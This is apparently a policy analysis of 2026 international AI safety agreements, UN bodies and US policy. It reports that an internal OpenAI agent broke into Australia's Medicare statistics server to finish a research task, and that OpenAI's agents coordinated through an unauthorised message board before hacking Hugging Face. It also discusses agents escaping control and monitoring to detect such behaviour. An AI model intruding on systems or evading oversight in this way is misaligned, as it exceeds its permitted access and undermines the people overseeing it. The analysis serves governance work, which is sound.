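The leaders who signed make three requests, each to a different audience. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. This is an odd request to make of companies, because a test is mandatory only if someone else can require it. Parliaments could require it, but the leaders do not promise to propose a law. The request also ties testing to a model's release, although a model can do damage before then.

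The signatories' second audience is governments and regional organisations, which they say should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Because the signatories are mostly addressing themselves, this is the closest the document comes to a promise. They could have gone further by naming an office to receive the reports or by defining a serious incident.

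Finally, they ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution, an idea with its own supporters and difficulties.

The Call is therefore a shared political position that created no procedure. It is still useful evidence of demand, because the leaders of Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the same request for incident reports even though their countries have different interests in AI.

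### The Paris Declaration

France tried a different mix of signatories, with governments and companies signing the same text. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, and about 50 people joined by video, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign. The Élysée calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

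The number of signatories also depends on the source. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November, while the Dutch list has nine of each. The governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were not in the earlier count. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer in the earlier count, as well as Germany and Australia, which had both signed the Call.

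Much of the declaration uses the language of commitment, but the verbs vary widely. One way to sort them is by whether an outsider could ever point to a breach.

| Subject | Who | Operative words | Could an outsider identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of shutting down models, including in training and internal use | Developers | "commit to implement" | Yes, with access to the company |
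| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Yes, if a hidden risk came out later |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Yes |
| Publication of evaluation findings | All | "agree to publish" | Hardly, since it covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Compliance with safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Only where a national authority has set or recognised standards |
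| Independent evaluation | Developers | "where appropriate" | Hardly |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | "recognize the need" | No |
| Real-time monitoring inside companies | Developers | "recognize the importance" | No |
| Timely information on serious incidents | All | "recognize the value" | No |
| A new mechanism for cooperation on incidents | All | "exploring whether" | No |

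None of these commitments has a deadline.

The signatories undertake to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape control. They also promise a public repository of tests and results, which would help governments with few testers of their own. They mention the international network of AI safety institutes as a way to make results comparable. Because all this work is still to come, a signatory could do little of it for two years and say that the framework is in preparation.

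The firmest duty is the one on shutdown, in the accountability section. It extends to training and internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents caused their trouble there. But developers promise to shut down only operations "within their control". An agent that has copied itself to rented servers may be outside that control, and so is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The signatories acknowledge part of the problem by mentioning abliteration, a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not say what a developer should do about it.

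Alerts get the weakest treatment. The section opens with all parties "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed text only has them recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone, with better sharing of alerts among the three priorities. His account fits the opening sentence but somewhat overstates the rest of the section.

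The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The comparison with Seoul supports the criticism. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to specify their own risk limits and to stop if they could not stay within them. The Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork but do not repeat that promise. They do go further than Seoul on shutdown during internal use and on protecting whistleblowers.

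### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to take similar ideas to the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He also quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute told him that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development, though how far it will go is "highly uncertain".

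There is no text of the compact yet. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

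The first three largely overlap with the Paris Declaration, and the fourth is closer to a hope. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which may be more useful than another declaration to a government without its own testers.

The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico analysis, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" for AI. It compares Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who rallied rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison makes the plan look more promising than it is, because the United States was among the governments that agreed with Brown.

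This time the United States has opposed new AI oversight bodies. The G20 decides by consensus, and before its Miami summit a White House official said the United States would press members not to create any, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Within days, all members had backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Later that month, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after President Trump spoke there against any such scheme, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

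Parts of the compact could fit those principles. Quick incident reporting needs no new regulator because existing cyber security agencies can receive the reports, and an agent breaking into a government server is a demonstrated harm. Burnham's main worry, AI that improves itself without human direction, is much harder to include because a government could always call it hypothetical. He may have to choose between a weak text that all members accept and a stronger one that only some do. The stronger text would create a true coalition of the willing, which would put him in the position Macron is already in.

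Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The case for starting with willing governments seems to support the opposite order, in which a country legislates at home and then invites others to match its law. Australia has had more reason to take this approach and is closer to doing so.

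### The Medicare breach

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show in unusual detail how one cross-border warning went wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lays them out by date. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and got in.

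OpenAI later explained that the model had used the portal's public interface to run its own commands on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

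The whole delay comes to 92 days, in three parts.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Nearest duty in the texts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Paris: real-time monitoring, which developers "recognize" as important |
| OpenAI knows and Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | Paris: timely information on incidents; Call: shared reporting; Compact: quick reporting |
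| The warning moves through the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 | None; no text requires a named contact point |

Diplomats have paid the least attention to the longest stage, when an agent's behaviour goes unnoticed. Until someone notices it, the company cannot report it and nobody can use a shutdown switch to stop it. The monitoring language in the Paris Declaration comes closest to covering this stage, but it refers to "emergent capabilities", meaning new things a model turns out to be able to do. OpenAI needed to monitor what its agents were actually doing. The Call's testing before deployment would not have helped either, because this agent was never deployed to the public.

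Reporting duties would have shortened the 29 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it wanted to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies, and that it now accepts it should have passed on its early findings. A fixed deadline would have changed that decision, but a promise of "timely" information might not have, since a company can always think that a complete report is worth waiting for. Britain's planned cyber security law would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Had a similar rule applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Services Australia would have had the email by 13 August, and the total delay would have fallen from 92 days to 64.

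Even then, OpenAI would have had to judge the breach serious enough to report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. The Paris wording is better here than the Call's because it covers serious cyber incidents and also "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. An agent that hacks a government server to finish a research task fits both descriptions, regardless of what it took from the server. Even if the breach was minor, the delay left Services Australia unaware of a weakness that a hostile intruder could also have found.

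Using a different address would have prevented most of the problems of the last nine days. Each government could publish a single staffed contact for AI incidents without any negotiation, but surprisingly, none of the texts includes this request.

It is also somewhat unclear who was obliged to share information with whom. Albanese signed the Call on behalf of Australia, but Australia is not on the Dutch list of Paris signatories. That list includes OpenAI but not the American government. If a similar breach happened again, OpenAI could inform Washington and consider that it had shared timely information with a government, but Washington made no promise in Paris to pass it on.

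Australia plans national legislation in response. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording does not commit the government to making reporting mandatory, and legislation is not due until 2027. The Australian Computer Society has also asked where the government will find enough qualified testers. But a law with a deadline and a penalty would do more to address those 29 days than anything in the Call or the declaration.

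### Standards without Washington or Beijing

The obvious weakness of this approach is that the United States and China signed neither text. They host the developers of the strongest models, so the willing governments are largely writing rules for systems built elsewhere. Google, Meta and one Chinese company signed the company commitments in Seoul, but Google, Meta and all Chinese companies are missing from the Paris list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) questions how much the commitments can achieve without the two leading countries and describes their enforcement as unclear.

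Supporters can reply that which companies take part matters more than which governments do. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the information and did not need American permission to write to Canberra. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now signed a text that covers reports from companies to governments. This is a gain, but the commitment is voluntary, and future managers could stop reporting. An American administration could also restrict what companies tell foreign governments about dangerous capabilities, and no Paris signatory could prevent that.

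A stronger reply is that governments control access to their own markets, so even one that cannot regulate a laboratory in California can set conditions for selling that laboratory's products at home. Companies often follow the European Union's rules worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. It works when the market is too large to abandon and when making a separate version for each country would cost more than making one that meets the strictest rule. Testing before release suits this approach well because developers sell roughly the same model everywhere, so a dangerous ability found in a test for European regulators would be just as dangerous elsewhere.

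Some evidence suggests that this approach works on AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. Google signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025, so its absence from the Paris list does not mean it rejects every outside standard. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to it.

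Incident reporting spreads less easily by this route. A company can report an accident in Europe to the EU, as the law requires, without telling anyone about a similar one in Kenya. Reports would reach other countries only if the receiving government passed them on, which the signatories of the Call asked for but did not set up. Unreleased models are even harder to cover. The agent in the Medicare case was not on sale, so no condition on its sale could have applied to it. Australia's plan avoids this problem by penalizing the company, which has other products to sell there.

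It is uncertain how far the United States would tolerate such rules. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argued that if the rest of the world agreed without Washington, the United States risked becoming a "rule-taker". The G20's endorsement of American-led principles in September 2026 suggests that most governments still prefer to include Washington, even if the text is weaker as a result. But Japan and Britain, two of the United States' closest allies, signed in Paris two months later without it.

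National rules may also converge without a formal agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists frontier-risk frameworks in China and the Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance from the EU and India. If rules do converge this way, a standard that the willing governments had already tried would be convenient for others to copy. However, rules on the same subject can still define an incident differently, and warnings depend on that definition.

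Market access gives governments less leverage over Chinese developers than over others. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and a user in Oslo can download one without its developer selling anything in Norway. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory entered a Norwegian server, neither the laboratory nor the Chinese government would have promised to warn Norway, and Norway is not part of the US-China channel.

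## The case for a worldwide institution

People who want a worldwide institution for frontier AI start from the fact that Norway and China both belong to the United Nations. No government can know in advance whose accident will affect it, and a pathogen designed with an AI model's help would spread to countries that never signed an AI agreement.

Supporters also argue that a worldwide institution would be fairer. In Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) takes the same view and calls for an international AI agency now.

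Both arguments are weaker for controlling frontier development than for dealing with its consequences. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China another 15 percent, according to UN figures quoted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026). Those two governments could therefore regulate most frontier training by themselves. But the possible victims live everywhere, and so do the people who might misuse a downloadable model. Universal membership adds most to warnings, emergency response and laws against misuse.

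### The Panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution A/RES/79/325. According to Fudan University, the Panel is designed to supply evidence and the Dialogue to give governments a place to discuss it. The United Nations says the Panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel.

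The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, found that AI agents' capacity to handle software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet the co-chairs thought recommending policies would politicise the evidence, so they chose not to, and a government can accept all of the findings without acting on them.

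All 193 UN member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and public institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Any body open to every state will probably also put capacity-building first, since most states have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about being left behind. An institution that gave them only safety duties would have trouble attracting them.

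The Dialogue's mandate also provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the Panel has a three-year term.

An older assessment already covers some of the Panel's work. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from society's growing dependence on AI. At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, participants said these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, a shared assessment has influenced rules in a country that had no duty to adopt it. Participants also thought the two reports were converging on the same risks, though this is less impressive because Bengio helps lead both.

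### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting and argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

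The speakers from outside government largely agreed on what to build. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their proposals:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses.
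- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify commitments, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

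Three of the four asked for shared incident reporting, and Delangue's traces would supply the details. But Xinhua does not report any of them asking for a new agency, and existing organisations could run much of this.

The five permanent members disagreed more widely. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister urged states to write rules together under the UN and build a global governance mechanism, while Britain's foreign secretary stressed company transparency and preparation for accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to be based on consensus among governments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated Beijing's usual position on the UN and wanted a widely accepted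 global framework soon, according to Xinhua.

China supports a UN framework for AI, but it could still refuse inspection. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. Washington may therefore not be the only obstacle to a worldwide institution, although The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) roughly contrasts its resistance with China's openness to international oversight within the UN.

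### What a new body would do

The Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposes an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Lawyers have begun to work out what such a body might be based on. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work on regulating AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited.

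Meeting when AI reaches a capability threshold is the least familiar part of the proposal. Suppose states agree to meet once any model can carry out a month of AI research without human help. When a developer's model passes the agreed test, the developer tells its government, which tells the institution's staff, who call the members together within a week. The members then compare evidence, ask whether other developers are close to the same level, and discuss what safeguards to require, but they need not agree to stop anything.

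The procedure depends on the developer and its government passing on the result. A company might put off the test, and a government might prefer to keep a powerful model secret. Without some independent check, the states that most need the meeting could be the last to learn there is a reason for one. Common standards would also help, because two laboratories using different tests could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

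### Three agencies as models

Supporters often compare the new body with existing agencies that do very different jobs.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, assesses published research but does not conduct its own studies or tell governments what to do. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, but a full round of reports usually takes five to seven years. The UN's AI Panel has copied this assessing role, but its members are independent of governments. This should make it faster, though governments may also find it easier to ignore a text they had no hand in writing.

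Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and its inspectors check that none has gone missing. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspection only at sites they volunteer. An AI agency built this way would inspect countries that have no frontier laboratories and depend on the goodwill of the two that have most of them, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters want.

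The IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology, including medicine and power, is one feature that would suit AI, because it means joining brings benefits as well as duties. An AI body could offer computing power, training or access to models on similar terms, which would respond to the governments in Geneva that ranked capacity-building first. The most likely suppliers are again the United States and China.

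Governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) through a convention they signed in Chicago in 1944. It sets standards for subjects such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and a state that does not follow a standard must say so. Its auditors examine how well each government supervises its airlines, not the airlines themselves. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other states can act on its findings. After its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating.

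This is probably the most useful of the three models for AI. Without needing access to a model's weights, auditors could check whether a government has an office to receive incident reports, the legal power to demand a test, and staff who can understand the result. An audit of Australia before June 2026 might have found that nobody had told AI companies where to send an urgent warning. The comparison fails on enforcement because open-weight models, unlike airlines, can cross borders without permission.

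### Functions that need American and Chinese consent

The different functions depend on the two leading AI powers to very different degrees.

| Function | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Works, using published research and whatever companies disclose |
| Set standards | Works among the other members, and reaches American and Chinese developers only through foreign markets |
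| Audit governments | Works for the members audited, who would not include the two that matter most |
| Call a meeting at a threshold | Members can meet, but may not learn that anyone has crossed the threshold |
| Inspect developers | Impossible in either country, so about 90 percent of the largest machines' computing power is out of reach |
| Impose binding measures through the Security Council | Impossible, since either can veto them |

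The veto is less of an obstacle than it appears, because no permanent member can block a Security Council meeting. Calling one is a procedural decision that needs nine of the fifteen votes. International assessment of AI has also gone ahead without full American support. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the United States alone pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Panel still published its findings ten months later, and an American official spoke at the Geneva session.

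Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that UN talks cannot bind either power but considers them more useful for other countries. If countries agreed on common evaluation methods, a developer in a smaller economy could prove its compliance once instead of paying for a separate certificate in each market. Common methods would be worth having, but they would do little about an AI agent that escaped from a Californian laboratory.

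### Slowness and the rival projects

The first two sessions of the Global Dialogue are about ten months apart. At the rates the Panel reported, the software tasks that agents can handle would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in that period. If a report took seven years, as the climate panel's sometimes do, and the slower rate somehow lasted that long, they would grow about 4,000-fold. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* raises a similar worry about the Security Council, whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 and whose diplomacy moves more slowly than the technology.

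In September, just as the General Assembly opened, the Panel published a brief on AI agents that described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before hacking Hugging Face in July. Defenders can point to this speed, since two months is fast for a UN body. But an incident alert needs to arrive within hours, and no UN institution yet has the staff or the authority to send one.

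The objection about rivalry is harder to answer, because each power has been building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China's premier had proposed it a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places over five years.

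The American project, Pax Silica, concerns supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals, and had 24 signatories after a June summit in Washington. At the summit, State Department official Jacob Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty", countries' freedom to contribute to new technology through partnerships, as an alternative to restrictive rules, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

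Participants in the Brookings discussion were unimpressed by both WAICO and Pax Silica. They saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Some feared that the two together would make governments see AI governance as a choice between camps. Participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. The two countries did agree on their incident channel that month, but outside the UN.

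Still, the camps overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and Germany belongs to Pax Silica and signed the Call for Control. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO appears to bar its members from joining the other. Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the body a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals, and Fu told the Security Council that more countries were welcome to join. One participant at Brookings thought the UN could coordinate the work of these bodies without creating a new framework. However, the bodies would need to be doing comparable safety work, and neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has published tests or incident rules that the UN could coordinate.

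### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House's March 2026 paper makes the most developed case that a strong institution is out of reach for now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies, because it can regulate them at home whenever it wants. Developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and put access ahead of strict rules. Public bodies also lack money. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it created its AI Safety Institute, and the paper says major laboratories spend more than that in a week. The paper argues that better summits will not change any of this but that a disaster might, partly by weakening the governments that usually block agreement.

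The paper's examples include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. The three model agencies are a partial exception. Governments wrote the Chicago convention because they expected air travel to grow after the war, and they created the climate panel without being forced to by a single disaster. The IAEA opened after Hiroshima but decades before Chernobyl. Foresight seems to have been enough for governments to agree on assessment, standards and even some inspection, but they accepted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents to other countries only after an accident.

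Even then, preparation mattered. When states adopted the convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl explosion, they already had an agency to administer it and voluntary guidelines from the year before to draw on. The Option Space, a newsletter, compared several past disasters and found that cooperation depended on five conditions already being in place when the crisis came. Covid-19 shows what can happen without such preparation. Chatham House calls the global response disjointed, and members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025.

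Chesterman and Hall object to waiting at all, and Liberia's ambassador made the same objection at the UN. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) paraphrases the ambassador as saying that the Security Council could not wait for "a total collapse" before building collective defences. This objection applies particularly to AI because nobody can choose the size of an accident, and one large enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing might be the catastrophe that the institution was supposed to prevent.

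The two sides want governments to do many of the same things now. Chatham House proposes drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly in an emergency, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. Negotiators would leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. This makes it easier to begin, but governments would then have to decide hurriedly, in an emergency, who may inspect a laboratory.

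The existing UN bodies could do some of this preparation if they last. Representatives of 128 countries and organisations raised AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from five in 2022, so governments are at least paying attention. But unless they renew the Global Dialogue after May 2027, they would have to agree on a forum before they could discuss how to respond to a serious accident in 2028.

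## Two objections: cooperation gives away too much, or does too little

Supporters of the US-China channel, the Paris Declaration and a new UN institution disagree about which governments should take part, but they expect agreements between governments to make frontier AI safer. Two groups of critics doubt this, for opposite reasons. President Trump and his officials argue that international rules would hold back the United States while its rivals went ahead, and they see the American lead as a form of security in itself. The Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue that companies could report every accident and run every test and still build a system that nobody can control.

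### The American case against global rules

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told other leaders that super intelligence (SI) was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, he then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it.

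Other reporters heard "globalist" instead of "robust", including Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* and, in Turkish translation, Anadolu Agency (2026) in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*. Opposition to robust regulation would rule out a strict American law, but if Trump said "globalist", he might oppose only international rules. "Globalist" is more likely to be correct, because two news agencies reported it and it matches what Trump told the United Nations in September.

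In practice he has resisted both kinds. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists among his achievements a December 2025 order meant to spare AI companies the cost of complying with differing state laws.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, divided that race into three goals: the United States must make the best technology, make American-led systems the default worldwide, and secure the supply chains both depend on. Global rules could interfere with the first two goals. At the New Delhi summit in February,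 the American delegation rejected global governance and offered allies "AI sovereignty" instead, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

These statements are mostly about prosperity and power. The safety argument for the same policy is that whoever first reaches a dangerous capability decides how carefully to proceed. A developer a year ahead of its rival can spend some of that year on testing and defences, but without a lead it would fall behind by doing so. Rules that only some countries obey make it more likely that a country ignoring them will get there first and make that decision.

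How much this matters depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a rule slows its laboratories by 10 percent while Chinese laboratories ignore it. The lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and disappears in five years. If the rule slows American work by 30 percent, the lead lasts only 20 months. But reporting an escaped agent might take some engineers an afternoon, which has no measurable effect on the lead. So the argument is much stronger against limits on training than against requirements to report incidents.

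### The White House Accord

The administration does have a safety policy, but it is a domestic and voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

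1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
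3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord is in some respects firmer than the Paris Declaration, whose signatories hedged on independent evaluation and on monitoring inside companies. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the accord, and they are not among the Paris signatories. A defender of American policy can fairly say that Trump got more of the leading developers to sign than Macron did.

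The accord does much less to keep outsiders informed. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves telling another government about an accident. If OpenAI had followed all four layers perfectly in June 2026, its agent might never have entered Australia's Medicare statistics service. But if the agent had got in anyway, the accord would not have given Australia a stronger claim to a prompt warning.

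The signatories also disagree about what they signed. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the document only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which is consistent with Amodei's view.

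The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check against, though the Paris signatories set no deadlines.

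The government also reviews frontier models itself, under a confidential, voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, the American advocacy group ARI published its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking Trump to release the framework. Secrecy may be sensible for a test that involves pathogens, but it also prevents foreign governments from judging how much an American review protects them.

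### The San Francisco Declaration

Trump's officials accept some international commitments. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of the American supply-chain project Pax Silica. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), which relays the State Department's release, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A Financial Times report, relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, listed only nine governments in all, leaving out Singapore.

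The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile actor a large military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of SI.

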